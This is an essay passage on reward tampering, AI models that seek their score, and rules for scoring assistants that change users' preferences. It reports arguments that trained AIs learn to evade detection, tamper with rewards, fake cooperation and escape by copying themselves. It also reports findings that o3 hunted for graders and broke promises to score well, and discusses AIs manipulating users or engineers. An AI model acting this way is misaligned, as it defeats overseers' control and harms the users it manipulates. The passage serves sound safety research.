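Byrnes makes a similar argument about traps for misbehaving AIs in *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025). A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times for trying to escape still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the gate open. An AI caught in a trap would likewise learn more about which actions get caught, and it could still value breaking rules undetected.

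The quality of detection matters. Suppose an AI has 100 chances to tamper, gains 10 points each time it succeeds and loses 10 each time the designers catch it. If it tampers every time, they catch 95 of its attempts.

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Never tamper | 0 |
| Always tamper | −900 |
| Tamper only when nobody will notice | 50 |

Training favours the third policy if the AI can tell which attempts will go unnoticed. Even perfect detection would only restore the tie between the two goals, because that AI would then never tamper in training and would score 0, the same as an honest one.

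Byrnes argues that training need not favour the simpler rule "never tamper", because learning systems handle exceptions well when the exceptions earn reward. For example, a game-playing AI can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad unless they have turned blue. The prison analogy is less convincing, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he first tried to escape. An AI that has never succeeded at tampering may not want to tamper, and Byrnes's argument relies on some of the AI's early misbehaviour having worked.

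Some evidence suggests that correcting a model after it has learned to cheat is only partly effective. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review cautions that the training sequence was artificial and might not arise naturally.

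Opportunities to tamper are more useful as a test than as training. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training process inside a sealed container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. If the developers then train against accepting, the AI may learn not to believe such offers. Aiyen's hope of catching a hacking AI in the simulation therefore depends on keeping some tests out of training.

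### Guarding the scorer

Designers can also deny the AI any access to the register. This is necessary in training and often easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* notes that restricting a model's permission to edit its tests is generally simpler than altering its internal workings. But guarding the register also makes pursuing the preferences indistinguishable from pursuing the score during training.

A guard can stop an AI from tampering without changing whether it wants to. Byrnes illustrates this in the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* with a little boy who would love to climb Everest or commandeer a rocket. It is trivial to stop him from doing either, but stopping him from wanting to would mean following him around all day to keep him off every hill and climbing frame.

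*Reward Button Alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) considers how much useful work people could get from an AI that openly cares about its reward. Its reward comes from a physical button, and after seeing someone press it a few times, the AI wants more presses. Its owner could put $100,000 in an account for it and promise to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from that account, if lawyers and accountants find nothing wrong in the meantime. This works until the AI can seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it.

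Starting-preference scoring protects the gardener because the formula includes the gardener's preferences. It doesn't include the preferences of the engineers who run the server, so an AI that cares about the score could gain by persuading an engineer to change it. That would also be preference manipulation, with the engineer as the target instead of the gardener.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a stronger safeguard in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI would value secret numerical keys, which its operators would release one at a time and destroy if it tried to seize them. The first key would be worth 99% of the utility the AI could ever obtain and the second 99% of the remainder, so the AI would gain little by rebelling to get later keys. Bostrom argued that such an AI would always cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next key and cooperating carried less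 than a 1% risk. He also noted that the AI might not trust its operators to release the keys. Byrnes thinks the keys would be only marginally better than a button, and that Bostrom's version assumes designers can give an AI a chosen utility function, which current training can't do.

Once the AI works with real people instead of simulated ones, the simulation no longer scores it. Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intended. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeker might keep acting as though it were still in training, in which case it would behave well for as long as it considered that possibility worth acting on.

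### Judging plans by present values

Byrnes also gives a reason for optimism. People can understand how an addictive drug works without becoming addicted, because before the first dose they judge the plan to take it by the values they already have, and many decide against it. An AI that plans ahead could judge tampering the same way, much as an agent using current-reward-function optimisation does by design. If it has come to value the gardener's tomatoes, it will rate the plan to overwrite register 7 by how many tomatoes the plan produces.

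In one thought experiment, someone secretly fits you with a brain implant and uses a remote control to trigger a pleasant reward whenever you look at wispy clouds. You come to enjoy looking at them. When you later learn about the implant, you don't immediately stop liking clouds and start trying to get the remote control.

This helps only if the AI has good values by the time tampering becomes possible. By the same reasoning, an AI that already cares about the register would judge every plan by the register, including plans to correct it.

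What an AI comes to value depends partly on what it perceives just before the reward. Byrnes expects the button AI to want presses because it can see them. If the designers hid the button, the reward would seem to come from the task. The gardener's designers could likewise hide the score, so that the last thing the AI observes before its reward is a plot full of tomatoes. A reader objected that this approach is too delicate, because a dim agent might be content with videos of the button, a smarter one would want real presses, and one smarter still would follow the wire to the reward itself. Byrnes replied that knowing about the wire doesn't by itself change what an agent values.

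He is much more pessimistic about most reward functions. In a 2025 post, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and the state of the world, not on what the AI is thinking. Starting-preference scoring is behaviorist in this sense, because the scorer reads a log of what happened. Byrnes argues that such a scorer will always miss some well-hidden misbehaviour, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. He adds that a copy of the AI loose on the internet, gathering money and computing power, would help it pursue almost any goal it had learned. He therefore expects a capable AI to look cooperative while waiting for a chance to release such a copy.

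His argument is weaker inside a simulation with known preferences, where the scorer has an exact formula and a full log. That scorer misses only what the designers left out of the formula or the log, such as a poisoned well. Human judges miss more, and so do scorers that learn from human judgements.

Byrnes says the argument isn't airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy. It mainly concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that learns as he thinks the brain does. He accepts that training on human ratings hasn't made chatbots plot to escape, and he thinks this is because they get most of their abilities from reading text. He has also revised the post in response to objections. One reader argued that each generation of well-behaved AI could help to supervise a slightly more capable successor. Byrnes agreed that this was a valid counterargument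 to what he had written, though he rejects the plan for other reasons. He also grants that the pessimistic argument applies to some versions of his own proposed remedy, a reward that takes account of the AI's thoughts.

### Do trained models target the scorer?

Current language models offer some evidence, although nobody trained them on simulated agents with stored preferences. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted small test worlds for language models and concluded that reward hacking follows from capable models optimising imperfect measures. That finding is about wrong scores, which Aiyen's design is meant to fix. For the register example, we need evidence about models whose score is right.

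In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for signs of this in o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They examined versions saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. As training continued, the model's written reasoning referred more often to how it might be graded or monitored, even in a task where the total length of its reasoning barely changed. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during training, however. The model paid more attention to the scorer without much open cheating, as one would expect if pursuing the score and pursuing the intended goal produce the same behaviour.

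Safety training had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of responses with reasoning about graders fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another, which tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet say whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or had stopped writing about them. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward*, they add that further capabilities training after safety training increased such reasoning, though they hadn't studied this in depth. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* questions the whole interpretation and checks it against the published transcripts.

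Højmark and colleagues avoid relying on what models write. They change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. For each comparison, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers in a given style f, the measure is

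R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader. The documents must describe conflicting preferences, because when they gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended target in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

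They then applied the method to the saved versions of o3. Across 14 coding tests, its tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In a further experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could complete the task only by using it.

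| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader would reward. The late version therefore often acted against what it believed its developers wanted when it believed this would score well. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the public release of o3. The increase was also small or uncertain in some coding tests.

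According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented its grader internally, and that this representation became more pronounced during training. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model had been using it. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a task's hidden tests.

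Designers could test an assistant trained with simulated agents by training two copies of it on opposing documents, if the assistant can absorb beliefs from documents. One copy would learn that gardeners want yellow tomatoes and the scorer rewards red ones, and the other would learn the reverse. An assistant that serves gardeners would grow the colour they want in both cases. The result would apply only to situations like the ones tested, since a model may reason about its grader in some settings and not in others.

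Starting-preference scoring can fix the specification, so that the number in register 7 correctly measures what the gardener wanted. It doesn't determine whether the AI learns to pursue the gardener's preferences or the number, or whether an AI that pursues the number can tamper with it. Designers would have to test the learned goal and secure the scorer separately, and the scorer would have to stay secure against an AI more capable than the one they trained.

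## When are starting preferences the wrong standard?

Even if the scorer is secure and the AI pursues the gardener's starting preferences, the outcome can be bad for the gardener, because the preferences someone holds when an interaction begins may not be the ones most worth serving. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, including starting-preference scoring, and concluded that every rule either rewards some influence people would object to or allows the AI to do very little.

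### Lock-in

Scoring by starting preferences protected Bob only because he began by disliking conspiracy theories. If he begins as a believer, constantly exposing him to them scores 1,000 over ten steps and leaving him alone scores −1,000. The AI also converts him back if he ever stops believing.

Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for unnaturally keeping a person's preferences the same throughout an interaction. They adapted it from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use for the possibility that advanced AI could freeze a society's values.

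Lock-in can occur even when a system doesn't change a user's preferences. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants, then trains over long simulated conversations to provide it. Charlie currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise soon have begun to question them.

Measuring the person's preferences again from time to time is an obvious fix, but it can bring back the incentive that starting-preference scoring removed. Suppose the AI trains to maximise its total score over two sessions, each scored by Bob's preferences at the start of that session, and Bob starts the first in his natural state. Exposing him at the last step of the first session lowers the AI's score by 110 points. He then starts the second session as a believer, so each exposure earns 100 points instead of the 10 the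 AI would have earned by leaving natural Bob alone. If the second session has at least two steps, the AI gains at least 180 points there, so it does better by changing Bob's preferences before they are measured again.

Designers could train each session separately, so that no reward from the second reaches the first. That removes the reason to use the first session to prepare Bob for the second, but it doesn't free a Bob who was a believer from the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who is locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are.

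Sometimes a person wants their starting preferences locked in. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he ordered once he could hear the Sirens. Alice similarly asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. A scoring rule based on Ulysses's latest preferences would have rewarded his sailors for steering onto the rocks. Lock-in is therefore a fault only when the later preferences should count, and the scoring rule cannot distinguish those cases.

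### The poet who hates poetry

Serving the starting preferences can also destroy them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he finds that he dislikes the life.

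Under starting-preference scoring, the AI's best plan is to encourage Derek at every step, because the ambitious Derek would approve every time. Derek the poet rates each further step of that life at −10. After a year of daily steps, his ratings add up to −3,650, while the AI's score counts every step as a success. The score doesn't depend on the poet's ratings, so the AI's best plan would be the same if he rated each step at −10,000. This is why Carroll and colleagues say that starting-preference scoring can be arbitrarily bad by the person's later preferences.

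The AI has an influence incentive here because every best plan changes what Derek wants. It makes him harder to please, so it isn't changing his preferences to make him easier to please.

According to the paper's appendix, an AI that rates each new plan by Derek's current preferences encourages him while he is ambitious and leaves him alone while he is unhappy. If leaving him alone restores his ambition, as another of the paper's results implies, the AI would then encourage him again, and Derek would keep taking up poetry and giving it up.

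The encouragement may not be wrong, since Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness and people do choose vocations they know will be hard. Real-time scoring would leave him comfortable but his greatest wish unfulfilled. Carroll and colleagues label the encouragement undesirable, but say this is their own judgement and that readers may object. The stronger complaint is that the scorer would recommend the same plan whether Derek was mildly disappointed or in despair.

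The appendix gives a second example with a cruder mechanism. A man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates this at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three and so drink two. By his starting preferences, this result is perfect and scores 0. But the anxious man now wants three, worries about it, and rates the same two units at −5. The paper admits that the example is implausible, but most people have seen a health campaign that works roughly like this.

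### Wireheading approved in advance

Under the scoring rule, Aiyen was right that an AI works correctly if it wireheads an agent who already wanted to be wireheaded. Whether the designers should accept that depends on how the agent came to want it.

Addiction is the clearest case where starting preferences are the wrong standard. Suppose someone else forced heroin on the person in *Heroin model* the day before the AI arrived. The AI has manipulated nobody, but the person's starting preference is now a craving for heroin, so the scorer rewards supplying more. Preferences fixed "in advance" are fixed only before this AI's first action, which may be after whatever produced them.

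If a simulated agent starts out addicted to a drug, its designers could set the starting point earlier and score by what the agent wanted before its first dose. That would work, but only because the designers had already decided that a craving should count for less than the preferences it replaced. The rule of scoring by starting preferences gives no reason to go back one day rather than one hour or ten years.

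A person who has never been wireheaded may also be wrong about what it would be like. Some of these mistakes are ordinary false beliefs, as when an agent thinks it would still enjoy its garden afterwards. Carroll and colleagues mention that a scorer could rate every event as the person would if their beliefs were correct, and a simulation's designers can supply those beliefs.

Other mistakes are harder to correct because the agent lacks an experience rather than a fact. Several philosophers doubt that anyone can choose rationally in such cases. According to Carroll and colleagues, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a big enough decision changes the basis on which a person would judge it. L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard concluded that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. In a simulation, designers can run a partial test by wireheading a copy of the agent and letting the original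 watch. But the original sees only that the copy is content. The copy knows what that contentment is like, and by then it is no longer the agent whose approval was in question.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. A DR-MDP can't directly represent such a wish, because each reward function scores actions and states of the world, not changes from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score those changes.

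Starting preferences can be the wrong standard when a person wants to change them, and adding a value for that wish doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smoker rates each cigarette at 3 and being rid of the craving at 20, counted once. If the AI must choose between supplying one cigarette per step and curing the craving, it chooses the cure when six steps remain (20 against 18) but cigarettes when seven remain (21 against 20). If it can do both, its best plan is to cure the craving and keep handing over cigarettes the smoker no longer wants, because the scorer still uses the old preferences. To respect the wish to quit, the scorer would have to adopt the new preferences once the person had moved to them in a way the old ones endorsed.

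Aiyen's position is strongest with that addition. If an agent wants stimulation, knows what it involves, and on reflection wants to be the kind of agent that wants it, then its own preferences give no grounds for objection, and anyone who still objects is appealing to a standard from outside the agent.

### Other standards

Most of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare with starting-preference scoring are meant to avoid its faults or those of real-time scoring. In the table, r_t(θ) is again the reward for step t according to preferences θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

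| Rule | What the AI maximises | Purpose | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | The sum over all steps of r_t(θ), averaged over the θ the person would hold at step t under π_noop | Let people change as they would have without the AI | Gives up on helping anyone to change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | r₀(θ₀) + … + r_{H−1}(θ_{H−1}), choosing only among policies that leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Rule out influence, then serve current wants | May permit little besides inaction |
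| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) alone, at each step | Hide later gains from the AI | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | r₀(θ*) + … + r_{H−1}(θ*), for one chosen θ* | Serve the preferences the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | No single total; the policy must be at least as good as π_noop for every θ the person could reach | Permit only influence that no version of the person would regret | Often permits only inaction |

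The rules lead to these recommendations for Bob, Derek and the clickbait user. Bob starts in his natural state and has at least three steps left.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-preference | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Real-time | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| After-the-fact | Convert | Encourage until the last step | News |
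| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait while the user is fresh |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

News counts as the inactive option for the clickbait user, so only the constrained rule and ParetoUD give an acceptable answer in all three columns, and that answer is always to do nothing. Privileged reward has no row because its answer depends on which version of the person the designers choose.

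Natural-shifts reward fixes lock-in. If Bob starts as a believer, he would lapse after one step without the AI's influence, so the rule uses the believer's ratings for the first step and natural Bob's for the rest. The best plan is then to expose him once and stop, which scores 190 over ten steps. The rule changes nothing for Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so his natural preferences are the same as his starting ones. The natural course also does not always deserve protection. If someone would slide into an addiction without any help from the AI, this rule would give them an assistant that serves the addiction as it grows.

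The constrained rule uses real-time scoring, which is harmless once the AI can't affect the preferences used for scoring. But the constraint requires that every course the person's preferences might take remain exactly as likely as it would have been without the AI's influence. No successful therapist or teacher could satisfy it. A therapist, for example, would have to leave a patient's despair as likely to continue as it was without treatment. The influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* is a looser form of the same constraint, but someone has to decide how large the budget should be.

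Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right preferences, θ*, to score by. Scoring by starting preferences is the special case in which they choose θ₀. For a simulated agent they could choose better, for example by writing down what the smoker would want without the craving. For people, Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find θ* and doubt both. One is to model every human bias and subtract it from what people say and do, but no existing method comes close to that. The other is to put people in a state where they judge well. Philosophers who have described such a state say it requires being fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and one of them, Roderick Firth, required omniscience.

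### Changes that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, sidesteps the question of which version of the person to serve. For each set of preferences θ that the person could come to hold under some policy of the AI, let

EU_θ(π) = E_π[r₀(θ) + r₁(θ) + … + r_{H−1}(θ)]

be the expected total under policy π when θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

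EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Doing nothing always passes, since it is as good as itself. To keep the AI from doing nothing needlessly, the rule also requires Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the AI may not choose one if another is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor of either career or do nothing. These invented ratings fit the description:

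| Judged by | Cook | Teacher | Stay stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The three versions disagree about which career is best, but all rate both careers above staying stuck. Both kinds of persuasion pass the test, and doing nothing fails the second condition. The AI is therefore allowed to influence Taylor, which the constrained rule would forbid. ParetoUD doesn't choose between the careers, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for making fair collective choices might.

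The rule never compares ratings from different versions of a person. Multiplying all of the cook's ratings by a thousand would change nothing, whereas under real-time scoring it would determine the outcome. An AI therefore can't gain by turning people into versions of themselves that give higher ratings.

The drawback is that each version of a person can veto a policy. Natural Bob objects to every exposure, so any policy that ever exposes him fails. Derek the poet would prefer not to have become a poet, so encouraging him fails too.

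Versions of a person that exist only because the AI could create them also get a veto. In the earlier example, the gardener wants tomatoes and has a bare plot. If the AI can't affect the gardener's tastes, it may grow tomatoes. If the AI is persuasive enough to make the gardener love bare soil, the soil-loving gardener becomes a reachable version, even if the AI says nothing. That version rates the untouched plot at 10 and the tomatoes at 0, so growing tomatoes now fails and the AI must leave the plot alone. A more persuasive AI can therefore be allowed to do less. Designers could exclude the versions that only manipulation would produce, but they would then have to decide which changes count as manipulation, a judgement ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

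ParetoUD can also be too permissive. The appendix lists frightening the water drinker into aiming for three units as a policy that passes. Every version of him would rather drink two units than one. The anxious version's worry counts equally against both options, because the test compares how that version would rate each outcome, not whether the man is better off as that version. The policy therefore passes even though his rating of his days falls from −1 to −5.

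*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 response to Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP paper, argues that this kind of robustness alone makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They added that if no useful action meets this standard, the designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. That suggestion is more persuasive for a news feed than for a tutor, whose purpose is to change what pupils know and care about.

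### Earlier selves and later selves

Philosophers debated which of a person's changing desires should count long before anyone trained an AI on people's desires. Most asked what the person should do, but an assistant that can change the person's desires is in a different position.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* discusses the present-aim theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to the aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory roughly equivalent to starting-preference scoring. The match is closer if the standard changes with the person's preferences, as in current-reward-function optimisation, because the theory also gives past aims no special authority. It favours the earlier preferences only at the moment of choosing. But an assistant may partly shape the aims a person has at the next moment.

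Parfit also separates desires by whether they are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still want to then. Derek, by contrast, might want his wish to be a poet fulfilled whatever he later feels. A scorer could drop conditional wishes when they fade and hold the AI to the rest. But if the AI loses a point at every step for an unmet wish and nothing for a faded one, it gains by making the wish fade. The scorer would therefore have to check whether the wish would have faded without the AI.

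In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, so neither earlier nor later preferences automatically decide it. For Bob, the calculation is the same as under decoupled approval, except that the weight of his believing self replaces the probability of exposing him. Exposure is therefore better once that weight exceeds about 35%.

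If the designers fix the weights on Bob's different selves before the AI acts, the AI can't gain by changing them. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, the AI can increase the weight of Bob's believing self by making it last longer. Over ten steps of constant exposure, that self is present for nine, the average comes to 800, and the result is the same as real-time scoring. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, but they worry that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision will make plans and then abandon them. They also ask whether Bob's low rating of conspiracy content already reflects how little he cares about his future believing self, in which case weighting the selves would count the same judgement twice.

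Pettigrew has applied similar thinking to nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. That test has the same weakness as after-the-fact scoring, and it would approve of converting Bob. Pettigrew proposed requiring people to agree both before and after. His test rejects Bob's conversion, but it allows wireheading that the agent wanted in advance and enjoys afterwards. ParetoUD extends the test to every version of the agent that could come about, so a version that no longer wanted the wireheading could veto it.

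*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, examines how people's preferences adapt, without their intending it, to what they can get. This is a reason to distrust starting preferences. Suppose the gardener has stopped wanting tomatoes because nothing has ever grown in the plot. Starting-preference scoring then rewards the AI for leaving the soil bare, just as it would if the gardener had always preferred bare soil. Preferences formed after a good harvest might be a better guide.

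*Constructive Alignment* describes research that extends the point to whole groups, whose wishes about work, care and risk form under unequal conditions. But Elster's argument doesn't justify always preferring later wishes. An AI could deliberately create the same match between what people want and what is available by talking the gardener into liking bare soil. People who have learned to enjoy the life available to them also aren't obviously mistaken, and an AI that tried to undo every adapted preference would make many contented people miserable.

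The researcher Nora Ammann asks which changes in a person's values are legitimate, a question she calls the problem of legitimate value change. If legitimacy depends on how a change came about, neither the earlier nor the later preferences have priority. The scorer would keep the starting preferences when the AI had changed them by deceit, and accept the new ones when the person had learned something true or thought the matter over. This fits common judgements about Bob and about the disillusioned reader of clickbait. *Constructive Alignment* similarly proposes that changes in what people value should stay coherent, rest on sound knowledge, give people more power over their lives and be changes they endorse on reflection.

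The same work gives reasons to doubt that a person has a single set of starting preferences to protect. Its survey of psychology and economics distinguishes short-term urges, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which coexist and often conflict. Asking people about their preferences can change them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether they must choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Designers of simulated agents avoid this measurement problem because they write the agents' preferences themselves, but if they include only short-term urges, they will train an AI to serve those urges.

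The AI could also game a test of legitimacy. Suppose the scorer adopts any new preference that the gardener reaches through true information. Growing tomatoes takes effort and leaving the soil bare takes none, so the AI could steer the gardener toward bare soil by describing blight, slugs and back pain accurately and at length without mentioning the taste of a ripe tomato.
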